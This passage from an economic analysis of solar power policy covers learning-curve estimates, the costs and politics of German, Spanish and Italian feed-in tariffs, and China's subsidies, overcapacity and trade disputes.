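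The time trend in the wartime labour data is also suspiciously fast, at 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year. Ordinary scientific progress is rarely that quick. The trend probably includes new machinery and methods that spread between factories because of the war, in which case demand caused some of the "outside" progress. Lafond and colleagues looked for such spillovers by adding total war production to their regressions, but the results were inconsistent across the three datasets.

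Other differences, however, suggest that production did less to lower costs in solar than in wartime manufacturing. American wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in very large numbers, which suits learning by repetition. Solar manufacturers have changed their cell designs several times, and each new design may depend on research that would have happened without the extra sales. Research also had more time to contribute over five decades of solar development than over five years of war.

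Solar manufacturers were not always under pressure, either. They were during the polysilicon shortage, and they cut thinner wafers, much as Ilzetzki's account would predict. But Chinese factories had plenty of spare capacity in the recent glut, so extra orders might have raised their profits much more than their productivity. There are few other episodes to check this against because very tight labour markets are rare, as Chodorow-Reich (2021) pointed out in a *Discussion* of an early draft of Ilzetzki's paper.

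The wartime studies therefore can't supply a learning rate for solar. They make it likely that demand explains some, but not all, of solar's experience curve. More direct evidence has to come from solar itself, such as the causal estimates for Chinese cities in the later section on China's support for solar manufacturers.

### What a government can infer

If the wartime split holds for solar, production caused half of the historical fall in module prices and outside progress caused the rest. The true exponent would then be about 0.19 instead of 0.38, and each doubling of production would lower costs by 12% instead of 23%.

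In the earlier example, manufacturers had built 10 GW of a technology that cost $1.00 per watt, and its rival cost $0.50. If production grows at solar's historical rate of 37% a year, the costs still meet after about six years, at 63 GW, and the learning investment is still $8 billion. The government is wrong about why the cost falls, but the investment is the same because outside progress lowers the cost just as quickly.

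The mistake becomes expensive if the government tries to go faster. If it buys enough to reach parity in one rush, outside progress has no time to lower the cost. Parity then takes 384 GW and a learning investment of about $38 billion, nearly five times as much as with steady buying. If nobody buys anything, outside progress takes between 11 and 12 years to halve the cost. Under these assumptions, steady buying brings parity forward by five or six years. That could easily be worth $8 billion for a technology the world needs soon, but it achieves much less than making a technology cheap that would otherwise have stayed expensive.

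A cautious government would therefore check whether its programme would still be worthwhile if the learning rate were half the published figure or less. It would also want evidence for the particular product, since military clothing and aircraft responded so differently to the same war. Lafond and colleagues recommend looking for a historical link between experience and cost before intervening, and supporting innovation more broadly alongside any targeted purchases. That link is necessary, but Nordhaus's algebra shows that a product can have a clear experience curve and still barely respond to a subsidy.

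## Feed-in tariffs in Germany, Spain and Italy

Germany, Spain and Italy installed more than half of the world's new solar panels between 2004 and 2012, and all three paid for them mainly with feed-in tariffs. A feed-in tariff is a guaranteed price, usually for about 20 years, for each unit of renewable electricity fed into the grid. The government sets the price, and investors decide how much to build. Much of the demand came in rushes before deadlines, although in theory the tariffs give manufacturers steady demand, which makes learning easier.

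Other subsidies work differently. A quota fixes the share of power that electricity suppliers must get from renewables and lets the price of meeting the requirement float. In an auction, the government chooses how much capacity it wants and gives contracts to the developers who bid the lowest prices. Net metering lets a household subtract the solar power it exports from the power it buys, so the subsidy depends on the retail price of electricity. An upfront grant covers part of the purchase price, however well the system later performs.

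### How the guarantee works

The owner of a new solar plant has a right to connect it to the grid, and the grid operator must take its electricity ahead of power from coal or gas plants. For the length of the contract, the operator pays the rate that was in force when the plant opened. Plants that open later get a lower rate, on a schedule published in advance, so manufacturers and installers know they have to keep cutting costs.

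The guarantee also makes financing cheaper. Suppose a rooftop system costs €4,000 per kilowatt, needs €40 of upkeep a year and produces 900 kWh a year for 20 years. If investors want an 8% return because they are exposed to the wholesale price of electricity, the system's power costs about 50 cents per kWh. If a guaranteed price persuades them to accept 5%, it costs about 40 cents. The panel is the same in both cases, but under the guarantee electricity customers bear the risk that power prices will fall.

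Those customers usually pay for the tariff through a surcharge on their bills. *Brief Analysis on the Current Debate about Costs and Benefits of Expanding* (Lechtenböhmer and Samadi, 2010) explains the German calculation. Grid operators add up the year's tariff payments, subtract the market value of the electricity, and divide the difference by the consumption subject to the surcharge. The surcharge therefore rises when wholesale prices fall, even if nobody installs another panel. It also rises for everyone else when the government gives heavy industry a discount, as Germany did.

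### When modules get cheaper faster than the tariff

At a tariff of 43 cents, the owner of the rooftop system above would earn €387 a year, or €347 after upkeep, a return of about 6% on €4,000.

Modules make up €2,400 of the system's cost. Over the next year their price falls by 40%, which lowers the cost of a new system to €3,040. The tariff falls by only 9%, as scheduled, to 39.1 cents, so a new owner earns about €312 a year after upkeep and the return rises to about 8%. Owners who borrow most of the money at a low fixed rate earn an even higher return on the money they put in themselves.

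To keep the return at 6%, the government would have had to cut the tariff by about 21%, to 34 cents. Each new system gets about 5 cents per kWh more than a 6% return requires, or roughly €950 per kilowatt over 20 years. Higher returns also attract more buyers. If they install 7 GW before the next cut, the overpayment comes to nearly €7 billion. Some of that money may go to installers and manufacturers instead of owners, since they can charge more when many people are trying to buy at once.

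These figures are close to what happened in Germany in 2009, when the scheduled cut for small roofs was 9%. Governments can respond by making cuts depend on how much people install. Germany introduced such a "corridor" in 2009, which automatically made the next year's cut larger if installations exceeded a target. But a yearly adjustment was too slow when prices could change that much in a few months.

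### Germany

Germany's first feed-in law took effect in January 1991. Its promoters were a small cross-party group of members of parliament, including a Bavarian conservative who wanted to help owners of small hydroelectric plants. The large utilities were busy taking over the East German power system and did little to oppose it. The law required utilities to pay wind and solar producers 90% of the average retail price, around 8.5 euro cents per kWh. This was enough to start a wind industry, but solar power cost several times as much.

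During the 1990s, Aachen and some other cities made their local utilities pay solar owners the full cost of generating their power. The Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG) extended that principle to the whole country in April 2000. Hermann Scheer, a Social Democrat, and Hans-Josef Fell, a Green, led the effort in parliament despite the economy ministry's reluctance. Environmental groups, farmers, engineering firms and the metalworkers' union supported them. As more people put panels on their houses and barns, more voters had a direct interest in keeping the law.

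The act paid 50.6 cents per kWh for solar and limited the total capacity that could qualify. The rate for new plants fell by 5% a year from 2002. The 2004 revision removed the limit and raised the rate for small rooftop systems to 57.4 cents, partly to replace a programme of cheap loans that had ended. The table gives approximate installations from official German statistics.

| Year | Small-roof tariff in January (cents per kWh) | New solar capacity (GW) |
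|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 45.7 | 0.1 |
| 2004 | 57.4 | 0.7 |
| 2006 | 51.8 | 0.8 |
| 2008 | 46.8 | 2.0 |
| 2009 | 43.0 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 39.1 | 7.4 |
| 2011 | 28.7 | 7.5 |
| 2012 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 17.0 | 3.3 |
| 2014 | 13.7 | 1.9 |

Germany added more solar capacity in 2010 than it had in total at the end of 2008. The government made extra cuts to the tariff that year, which brought the total reduction to 16%, but installations didn't fall until 2013, after it had cut the rate much further and moved to monthly reductions. By then it had committed to 20 years of payments for more than 22 GW of panels installed in three years. If the 2010 plants earned about 30 cents per kWh on average and their power was worth 5 cents, they cost customers about €1.7 billion a year until 2030.

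In 2010, Lechtenböhmer and Samadi expected no further major increase in the surcharge after 2011. They thought the rise had come from a few unusual events, including the drop in wholesale prices during the recession, and that the surcharge would settle at around 3 cents per kWh before falling. It reached 3.5 cents in 2011, 6.2 cents in 2014 and a peak of 6.88 cents in 2017. At the peak, a household using 3,500 kWh a year paid about €240 in surcharge, before value-added tax. The forecast depended on installations slowing after 2010, but Germans installed another 15 GW of solar over the next two years, and wholesale prices stayed low.

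The government cut the surcharge to 3.7 cents in January 2022 and to zero that July, when the gas crisis was pushing up electricity bills. Payments to plant owners continued, but they came from the federal budget, which spent around €18 billion on them in 2024. Most of this money goes to existing plants, and the last contracts from the boom years run until the end of 2032.

### Spain

Spain's Royal Decree 661/2007, issued in May 2007, offered solar plants of up to 100 kilowatts about 44 cents per kWh for 25 years, linked to inflation, and 80% of that afterwards. Plants between 100 kilowatts and 10 megawatts got almost as much. Spain is far sunnier than Germany, so each panel earned much more there. Developers split large solar farms into 100-kilowatt units with separate owners, which entitled the whole site to the top rate.

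Spain's target was 371 MW. Once capacity reached 85% of that, the decree gave developers at least another 12 months to finish plants and still receive the full tariff, with no cap on how much they could build. Spain passed the 85% mark within a few months, and the government set the deadline at the end of September 2008. Developers installed about 2.7 GW in 2008, over two-fifths of the world total, which brought Spain's capacity to around nine times the target. They bought their modules at the end of the polysilicon shortage, just before prices fell steeply.

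A new decree reduced the tariff to between 32 and 34 cents from the end of September and limited new plants to around 500 megawatts a year. Installations fell to less than 100 megawatts in 2009, and many of the firms that had grown during the boom closed or laid off most of their workers. Solar supplied about 2% of Spain's electricity that year and received about €2.6 billion in subsidies.

For years the Spanish government set retail electricity prices below the cost of supply and promised the utilities that customers would repay the difference later. This debt, the "tariff deficit", was close to €30 billion by 2013. Solar subsidies were only one cause, but they were an obvious target when the recession made a large increase in bills politically impossible.

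The government then changed the terms for existing plants. In 2010 it limited the number of hours a year for which solar plants could claim the tariff. In 2013 it abolished the tariff and promised owners a "reasonable return" over a plant's whole life, equal to the yield on ten-year government bonds plus three percentage points, or about 7.4% before tax. Officials counted past income towards this return, so a plant that had earned a lot early on could receive less later. They also based the calculation on standard costs for each type of plant, which hurt owners who had paid more or borrowed heavily.

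Foreign investors filed about 50 arbitration claims against Spain, mostly under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border investment in energy. Spain won the first decision on the 2010 changes, in *Charanne*, but has lost most of the cases about the 2013 reform. Tribunals have awarded investors more than €1.5 billion. Spain has resisted paying, and the European Commission decided in 2025 that paying one of the awards would be illegal state aid, so investors have asked courts in the United States, Britain and Australia to enforce the awards. The tens of thousands of Spanish families who had put savings into solar farms could not use the treaty against their own government, and the Spanish courts largely upheld the cuts.

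### Italy

Italy introduced its first *Conto Energia* ("energy account") in 2005 and replaced it four times in the next seven years. Under the first four schemes, owners generally received a fixed payment for 20 years on all the electricity they produced and could also use or sell that electricity, which made the schemes more generous than a German tariff of the same size.

Italy's second scheme, from 2007, paid between 36 and 49 cents per kWh. Its rates were scheduled to fall by 2% in 2009 and another 2% in 2010, while module prices roughly halved. In summer 2010 the government agreed a third scheme with lower rates for 2011, but parliament then passed a law that let plants keep the 2010 rates if their owners finished them by the end of that year and connected them by June 2011. Owners hurried to qualify, and the third scheme used up its money so quickly that the government replaced it after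 five months.

Italy's solar capacity rose from about 3.5 GW at the end of 2010 to 12.8 GW a year later, according to GSE, the state company that ran the schemes. That made Italy the world's largest solar market in 2011. The fourth scheme cut rates every month at first. The fifth closed to new plants in July 2013, after yearly payments for solar reached a limit of €6.7 billion. Italian panels produced about 22 terawatt-hours that year, so the average payment was around 31 cents per kWh, on top of the value of the power.

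In 2014 Italy's government also cut payments to existing plants above 200 kilowatts. Their owners could accept a lower rate in exchange for four more years of payments, shift some of the money from earlier years to later ones, or take a straight cut of 6% to 8%. The constitutional court upheld the law in 2017. A few investors went to arbitration, with mixed results and much smaller awards than in Spain.

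### Three ways to lose control of the bill

| | Germany | Spain | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year | 7.6 GW (2012) | 2.7 GW (2008) | 9.3 GW (2011) |
| Following year | 3.3 GW | under 0.1 GW | about 3.6 GW |
| Who paid at first | Electricity customers, with discounts for heavy industry | Customers, partly through debt | Electricity customers |
| Existing contracts | Kept | Replaced by a regulated return | Cut for larger plants |

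All three governments set a price for solar power while its cost was falling quickly, without an effective limit on the amount they would have to buy. Germany's main error was to cut its tariffs too slowly between 2009 and 2012. Spain announced a distant deadline with no limit on volume before it, and a single year's installations caused most of the harm. Italy extended its old rates just as modules were becoming much cheaper, despite the warnings from Spain and from its own second scheme.

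Spain's retroactive cuts may have done more lasting harm than its original tariff. A guarantee persuades investors to accept a low return, but they will ask for a higher one next time if they think a government might break its promise. Germany paid far more in total, but it never reduced the rate for solar plants that were already running.

### The cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide

Economists at RWI, a research institute in Essen, were the best-known critics of the German tariff. Frondel, Ritter and Vance made the case against it in *Die ökonomischen Wirkungen der Förderung Erneuerbarer Energien* (2009) and, with Christoph Schmidt, in *Economic Impacts from the Promotion of Renewable Energy Technologies* (2010). They concluded that Germany had spent enormous sums with "little long-term promise" for the economy, the environment or energy security.

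They calculated that solar power from a plant built in 2008 cost about 42 cents per kWh more than conventional power, and that the coal and gas plants it displaced would have emitted about 0.58 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh. Dividing the extra cost by the emissions avoided gives about €716 per tonne, compared with about €54 for wind. Emission permits in the European Union's trading system had never cost much more than €30 per tonne, so Germany could have avoided far more emissions for the same money elsewhere.

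A more radical objection is that solar subsidies don't reduce total emissions under the trading system. The system limits the total for Europe's power plants and heavy industry, so if solar panels reduce emissions in Germany, a coal plant in Poland can buy the unused permits and the total stays the same. Lechtenböhmer and Samadi reply that governments consider the expected growth of renewables when they set the limit, so more solar allows a tighter one. That is plausible over a decade or so, but the argument is weak for an unexpected boom after the limit is set.

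Lechtenböhmer and Samadi, who wrote their paper for an agency that promotes renewable energy, also disputed the size of the bill. RWI had put the cost of supporting ten years of solar installations at about €66 billion, which they considered 6% to 42% too high. Even the largest correction leaves roughly €40 billion. Their argument that the surcharge overstated the burden on customers was stronger. Wind and solar plants burn no fuel, so their output displaces the most expensive power stations and lowers the wholesale price for all buyers. In 2008 this saved buyers between €3.6 billion and €4.0 billion, against a net tariff cost of €4.65 billion. But as they acknowledge, the savings came out of other power producers' profits, so the policy was no cheaper for the country as a whole. Households benefited only if their suppliers passed the savings on.

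The critics' complaint about who paid is harder to answer. At the 2017 surcharge rate, a household using 3,500 kWh a year paid 1.6% of its income if it earned €15,000 and 0.4% if it earned €60,000. Poorer households use less electricity on average, but still more than a quarter as much as households with four times their income. The feed-in payments went to people who owned a roof or had money to invest, while tenants paid the surcharge and had little chance of getting any of it back. Moving the cost to the federal budget in 2022 made the burden fairer, because people with higher incomes pay more tax.

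The tariff was also an expensive way to persuade homeowners. Rausch (2026), in *Die Einspeisevergütung hat ihre Aufgabe erfüllt* ("The feed-in tariff has done its job"), reports research at ZEW, an economic institute in Mannheim, showing that homeowners value a euro of future solar income at only about 67 cents. An equally effective upfront grant would have cut the cost to the public by more than a third between 2012 and 2021. This is a serious argument against paying homeowners over 20 years. The argument doesn't apply to a company that can borrow against the guaranteed income, and a grant gives owners less reason to keep their panels working.

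The main defence of the tariff is that it always had aims beyond avoiding emissions in Germany. Pegels and Luetkenhorst (2014) assess German support against five aims, including innovation, competitiveness, climate and consumer costs. Lechtenböhmer and Samadi list cheaper technology among the benefits, since it would help other countries cut their emissions, but they don't quantify this benefit, and RWI's €716 figure excludes it.

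The experience curve gives a rough estimate of that benefit. Germany had about a third of the world's 100 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2012. If Germany had bought none and everyone else had bought the same amount, cumulative production would have been about a third lower, or about 0.6 of a doubling. At solar's measured learning rate of 23%, modules would have cost about 16% more that year. If only half of the measured exponent reflects the effect of production, the increase would have been about 8%. At solar's long-run growth rate, other buyers would have made up the missing production in a little over a year.

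That is a modest return on tens of billions of euros, but other countries would probably have bought less solar without Germany. Spain and Italy were following its example, more than 100 countries eventually adopted feed-in tariffs, and Chinese manufacturers built their first large factories to supply European buyers. If even half of the other demand depended on Germany, its purchases brought cheap solar forward by several years. Defenders of the tariffs are therefore probably right that lower prices worldwide were the main return. It is much less clear that Germany needed to buy as much as it did in 2010, at the prices it paid that year, to achieve this.

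### Germany's tariff in 2026

Owners of small rooftop systems in Germany can still get a fixed tariff for 20 years. The German solar energy society's guide *Arbeitshilfe EEG-Vergütungssätze* (DGS, 2026) gives the rate from August 2026 for systems up to 10 kilowatts as 7.70 cents per kWh for owners who sell only their surplus and 12.22 cents for those who feed in everything. The rate for new systems is now scheduled to fall by just 1% every six months, according to Bavaria's agricultural research centre (LfL, 2025). Large ground-mounted plants compete in auctions, where the average price was 4.84 cents per kWh in August 2025, according to PV Tech's *Germany lowers tender price cap for rooftop solar PV in 2026*.

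Germany passed 128 GW of solar capacity in August 2026, with more than six million systems, according to the industry association BSW-Solar (2026). Most of the growth now comes from open ground rather than small roofs. Fraunhofer ISE (2026), a solar research institute, counted 7 GW of new capacity in the first half of the year, including 3.7 GW on open ground and 2.2 GW in rooftop systems of up to 30 kilowatts.

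The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, argues that small systems now pay for themselves, because households save the much higher retail price on every kilowatt-hour they use from their own roofs. Rausch largely agrees, and wants the government to help only households that can't get credit. He also points out that a fixed price gives owners no reason to hold back power at midday, when it may be worth nothing. Fraunhofer ISE and the think tank Agora Energiewende warn that the planned changes could make small systems less profitable. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar lobby, industry and NGOs make last push to shape Germany's renewables* (2026) reports that the research institute EWI found a typical new system on a family home needs only 0.8 cents of support per kWh. BSW-Solar cited the figure to show that the tariff is cheap to keep, but the figure also suggests that most of these systems would be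 built with very little help.

The government's bill, which the German parliament first debated in September, would abolish the fixed tariff for new plants. According to the Bundestag's *Experten* (2026), systems below 25 kilowatts could still get one until the end of 2028, but only 5.2 cents for three years. Plants of 100 kilowatts or more would get contracts for difference, which guarantee a minimum income but make owners repay part of their earnings when prices are high. New European rules require such repayments from 2027, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal* (2026).

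On 30 November, negotiators for the governing parties agreed to keep 20-year payments for new roofs of up to 20 kilowatts until 2031. The compromise was withdrawn after the chancellery intervened, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2026). Government sources said it would have cost €20 billion more than the ministry's first draft, but €14 billion of that was for bioenergy. By 4 December it lacked majority support among the conservatives' own members, and ZDFheute's *EEG-Reform und Netzpaket* (2026) reported that parliament would not vote the following week. The European Commission's approval of the current scheme expires at the end of 2026. Without a new law by then, plants that open in January may get no guaranteed payment, and it is unclear whether a later law could grant it retroactively.

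## China's support for solar manufacturers

Europe's feed-in tariffs subsidized the people who bought solar panels, while China's early support went to the companies that made them. Subsidies for buyers raise demand for panels wherever they are made, so German electricity customers ended up paying for factories in Wuxi, near Shanghai. Subsidies for producers lower a factory's costs whether it sells at home or abroad. China eventually used both, along with subsidies for innovators, which pay for research or better methods that rival firms can copy.

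### Factories for export, 2000 to 2009

*How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm, 2023) argues that local governments and private entrepreneurs built China's solar industry, and that the central government mostly reacted to the consequences. The industry is often described instead as the result of a plan made in Beijing.

Many of the founders of China's solar manufacturers were scientists who had trained abroad, particularly at the University of New South Wales in Australia. One of them, Shi Zhengrong, founded Suntech in Wuxi in 2001 with about $6 million from companies linked to the city government. The new firms bought American and European production equipment, which came with much of the technology built in, and concentrated on running it at large scale. By 2007 their mass-produced cells were at least as efficient as those of foreign competitors. China had no national subsidy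 for solar electricity, so the firms exported more than 90% of what they made.

Cities offered manufacturers cheap land, tax relief and cash, and helped them borrow from state-owned banks. A local government or a state-owned company often guaranteed the loan, so the bank had less reason to worry about whether the factory would make money. Officials' promotions depended partly on local growth and employment, and a new factory improved both straight away.

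### A home market, 2009 to 2015

When European countries began cutting their tariffs, the central government responded by paying for solar plants at home.

China's Golden Sun programme, launched in 2009, covered 50% of the investment in grid-connected solar systems and 70% in remote ones. The subsidy depended on a plant's capacity instead of its output, so some developers exaggerated their costs, used poor equipment or never finished their plants. The finance ministry ended the programme in 2013 and demanded some of the money back. China had also introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011, which paid 1.15 yuan (about 18 US cents) per kWh for plants finished that year and 1 yuan (about 15 cents) for most later ones.

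In 2010 the central government named solar a "strategic emerging industry", which encouraged state banks to keep lending. Local governments continued to arrange loans for new factories even when the world already had too many. By 2013 manufacturers were exporting only 55% of their output, according to Nahm. Suntech, which had borrowed heavily to expand, defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013 and put its main Chinese subsidiary into bankruptcy.

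### Competition and automation since 2015

China then repeated Germany's mistake of cutting its tariff more slowly than costs fell. Developers earned windfall profits, and the country reached its 2020 target for solar capacity three years early. The fund that paid the tariff ran short of money. In May 2018 the central government abruptly cut its support for new plants and later moved to competitive bidding.

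The Top Runner programme, which began in 2015, reserved some sites for developers who used modules above a minimum efficiency. This rewarded manufacturers for replacing old production lines. Over the same period, they automated manual work and adopted diamond-wire saws, which waste less silicon as dust. Nahm credits Top Runner with helping to lower module costs, although manufacturers' profits stayed low and overcapacity persisted.

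### What the city subsidies achieved

In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much smaller the industry would have been without local support, which Nahm's history doesn't show. They searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 78 city policies that specified the size of a solar subsidy. Of these, 61 subsidised installation, 27 production and 12 innovation, with some covering more than one. Hefei, for example, paid 12% of the cost of a new production line, while Guilin gave 10,000 yuan to firms whose research centre won provincial certification. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one subsidy. The economists compared the dates when cities adopted subsidies with the patents, revenue and exports of 1,718 solar manufacturers.

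Cities that already have promising solar firms are more likely to subsidize them, so a simple comparison of subsidized cities with the rest would be misleading. The study therefore uses a method called synthetic difference-in-differences, with data from 2004 to 2020. For each group of cities that adopted a subsidy in the same year, it builds a comparison group from cities that never did, weighting them so that the two groups follow similar paths before the subsidy. The estimated effect is the change in the subsidized cities after the subsidy minus the change in the comparison group. For example, if patents rose from 10 to 22 a year in the subsidized cities and from 9 to 13 in the comparison group, the effect would be 12 − 4 = 8 patents a year.

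On average, a subsidy raised patenting by solar firms by about 64%, or 8.4 patents per city each year, and the number of firms by about 21%. The effects were still present 13 years later. The table shows Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' estimates for each type of subsidy, converted to approximate percentages.

| Subsidy | Patents | Number of solar firms |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 27%, not significant | 3%, not significant |
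| Production | 139% | 46% |
| Production and innovation together | 189% | 51% |

The ranking was the same for revenue, production capacity and exports. The effect on patents was about as large when the economists weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. This weighting matters because Chinese patents are fairly easy to get, so firms might have filed worthless ones to please officials.

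The weak result for installation subsidies may arise because buyers can get panels from factories outside their city, which leaves local manufacturers with very little gain. The method also can't detect the effect of European demand, which reached manufacturers throughout China and so largely cancels out when cities are compared. The estimates are good evidence about how a city can attract a solar industry, but they don't show that subsidies for buyers fail to lower the world price.

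The method assumes that the subsidized cities and their comparison group would have stayed on similar paths without the subsidies. This is hard to check for the cities that first adopted subsidies in 2007, because the data begin only three years earlier. The method also assumes that one city's subsidy doesn't affect other cities, which is false. In a July 2026 presentation, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues reported that patenting rose by about 45% in cities next to a subsidized one. The estimated effect is too small if such neighbours are in the comparison group, and too large if subsidized firms took business from them.

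A more serious problem is that the database includes only published subsidies with a stated amount. Bank loans and local guarantees are central to Nahm's account, but a city that arranged them informally would count as having no subsidy. The economists also couldn't reliably tell when policies ended, so they treated every adoption as permanent.

### From Chinese cities to world prices

Local gains don't necessarily produce a national gain, since a subsidy may only move factories from one city to another. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore built a model of the whole industry. Manufacturers in each city decide whether to enter the market, how much to produce and whether to pay for innovation, which lowers their own costs and, a year later, everyone else's. Local planners choose between solar and coal power. The economists set the model's starting point using data from before the subsidies,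 then looked for subsidy rates that would reproduce the estimated effects on patents and revenue. The rates were 16% for production, 8% for installation and 12% for innovation.

They then ran the model without the subsidies. Between 2006 and 2020, solar prices fell by 50% with the subsidies and 25% without, so the economists attribute half of the fall to city policy. They also attribute to it 45% of the growth in innovation and 38% of the growth in revenue. Their overall claim of 40% to 50% is based on these three figures. The innovation and revenue figures appear to be slightly too low, because the economists divided by the final level instead of the growth since 2006. Correcting this gives about 53% for innovation and 46% for revenue.

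The result for prices is much less secure. Actual module prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. Prices in the model fell far less, and Chinese policies account for half of that smaller fall. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that Chinese policies explain "almost two-fifths" of the global decline, and Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' summary for VoxChina says about half. Both statements treat a share of the model's price fall as a share of the actual fall.

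The model also assumes that solar manufacturers always charge 25% more than their marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), so it can't represent a price war. Some of the price fall in the model comes from manufacturers passing the production subsidy on to buyers, and that part would disappear if the subsidy ended.

The study's most optimistic claim is that Chinese citizens gained $1.65 for every $1 spent on the subsidies, or $3.24 including the value of avoided carbon dioxide. But the $1.65 is extra revenue for solar manufacturers, minus revenue lost by coal producers. Most revenue goes on wages, machinery and materials. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would count those as costs unless the workers and materials would otherwise have been idle, so the true return is probably lower. The simulation also stops in 2020, before the industry's recent losses.

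In the model, a policy that put most of the same budget into innovation returned $5.24 per $1, because knowledge spreads between firms. This is plausible, but no city subsidized innovation without also subsidizing production, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumption about how fast knowledge spreads. Halving the spillover between firms roughly halves the policy's gain for electricity consumers.

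### How much of the fall was due to China?

Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the fall in the cost of solar energy since 1957, a far smaller figure than *Ray of Hope?* gives.

Baumgärtner and Farmer start from a 10,000-fold fall in the cost of solar electricity since 1957. Costs had already fallen about 1,000-fold by 2005, before Chinese manufacturers became important in world markets, and have fallen tenfold since 2006. Chinese modules are about six times cheaper than modules in protected markets such as Japan, so they credit China with roughly half of the recent fall. If today's cost is 1, the 1957 cost was 10,000 and the 2006 cost was 10. China's half of the recent fall is therefore about 5, which is 0.05% of 10,000.

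This measures the fall in absolute dollars, which makes anything that happened after 2006 look trivial. Even if China had caused the entire fall since then, its share of the total fall would be 9 ÷ 9,999, or 0.09%. By the same measure, the next tenfold fall would add less than 0.01%, although it would make solar modules almost free.

The alternative is to count percentage falls, using logarithms, so that a fall from $100 to $10 counts the same as one from $1 to 10 cents. If *c*₀ is the starting cost, *c*₁ is the actual cost today and *w* is what the cost would be today without China, then China's share is

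ln(*w*/*c*₁) ÷ ln(*c*₀/*c*₁)

Solar costs have fallen tenfold four times since 1957. Three of those reductions came before 2006, so China could account for at most 25% of the total fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. Its actual share depends on *w*, what solar would cost today without China's contribution. If China caused "half of the recent fall", *w* could be about 3.2 times today's cost, measuring the fall on a logarithmic scale, or 5.5 times, measuring it in dollars.

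| Cost today without China | Since 1957, in dollars | Since 1957, in logarithms | Since 2006, in dollars | Since 2006, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times the actual cost | 0.02% | 12.5% | 24% | 50% |
| 5.5 times | 0.05% | 19% | 50% | 74% |
| 6 times (the gap with Japan) | 0.05% | 19% | 56% | 78% |
| 10 times (no fall since 2006) | 0.09% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The logarithmic measure is better for judging contributions to technical progress, because Wright's law and Moore's law both describe percentage falls in cost. On that measure, American, Japanese and European work before China's rise accounts for most of the progress since 1957, while China accounts for at least half of the progress since 2006. The dollar measure shows only how much of the original price had disappeared by a certain date.

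The useful measure of how much difference China makes to a buyer now is *w* itself, not either share. Chinese export modules cost about $0.11 per watt in late 2026. Paying six times that price would add about $0.53 per watt to the cost of a solar plant, which averaged $0.67 per watt in 2025. Without China, a new plant might therefore cost about 80% more, even though China's share of the fall in price since 1957, measured in dollars, is 0.05%.

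But the sixfold gap is only a rough guide. Japan's market is small and protected, and without Chinese competition Korean, Taiwanese or European firms would probably have built larger factories and lowered their own costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer also apply a gap in module prices to the cost of electricity, which depends on much more than modules. The true *w* could easily be closer to 3 than to 6.

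The share due to Chinese *policy* is smaller still, because China would have had some solar industry without subsidies. In the model in *Ray of Hope?*, panels are 50% more expensive in 2020 without the city subsidies. If that were also true of real prices, the subsidies would explain about 17% of the 91% fall in logarithmic terms. This estimate is a fairer summary of the evidence than "half", although it leaves out national policy and informal support and has the model's other weaknesses.

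### Overcapacity and selling below cost

Local governments also financed far too many factories. By the end of 2024, the industry could make more than 1,100 GW of modules a year, roughly double what the world was buying. China made 93% of the world's polysilicon, 97% of its wafers, 92% of its cells and 86% of its modules that year, according to Chinese industry association figures cited in CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*.

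A manufacturer that has already built a factory may have good reason to sell below its full cost. Suppose a module costs 0.70 yuan per watt in materials, power and wages, plus 0.08 yuan for the factory and machinery. At a price of 0.72 yuan, the firm loses 0.06 yuan on each watt. If it shuts the factory, it still has to pay for the building and machines, so it loses 0.08 yuan for each watt it would have made. Every firm in this position keeps producing, and prices stay low until some run out of money. Local governments that want to protect jobs can keep those firms going for years.

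Longi and Tongwei, two of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion and 7.0 billion yuan in 2024, or more than $2 billion together.

### Bankruptcies and tariffs abroad

Many foreign manufacturers failed as module prices fell. Solyndra and Evergreen Solar in the United States went bankrupt in 2011. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest cell maker, filed for insolvency in 2012, and SolarWorld followed in 2017. Chinese subsidies were only one cause. Solyndra's panels used no polysilicon, and they lost that advantage when polysilicon became cheap. European governments were also reducing their own support.

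The United States imposed duties of around 24% to 36% on most Chinese solar cells in 2012, after finding that manufacturers had received unfair subsidies and sold below fair value. The European Union followed in 2013 but let most exporters avoid its duties by selling at or above a minimum price, and ended the restrictions in 2018. China retaliated with duties on American and Korean polysilicon. Chinese firms moved some production to South-East Asia, and the United States later imposed duties on imports from there too. In 2026, the United States introduced minimum import prices on national security grounds. Bernreuter Research's *News on 2026* (2026) described the measure as "well meant, not well done".

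These duties protect local factories by making solar power more expensive for everyone else in the country. They also do little to reduce the larger risk of relying on China for nearly all wafers, since a module assembled in Ohio or Vietnam may still contain Chinese wafers.

### Forced labour in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-western China, produced about 45% of the world's solar-grade polysilicon in 2020. Its cheap coal power attracted the refineries, which use a lot of electricity. In 2021, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported that all four polysilicon manufacturers in the region had taken part in state labour-transfer programmes for Uyghurs and other minorities or bought materials from companies that had. People who refuse a transfer risk detention. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the region's labour schemes appeared to involve coercion. The Chinese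 government says the programmes are voluntary and reduce poverty.

Since June 2022, the United States has presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Customs officers have therefore held up many solar shipments. Manufacturers responded partly by separating their supply chains, using polysilicon from elsewhere for American customers and selling Xinjiang material to other countries. The European Union's ban on products made with forced labour applies from December 2027.

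Labour is a small part of the cost of refining polysilicon, so coerced labour probably contributed little to the fall in module prices. Coal power contributed more, but it also raised emissions.

### Beijing's campaign against the price war

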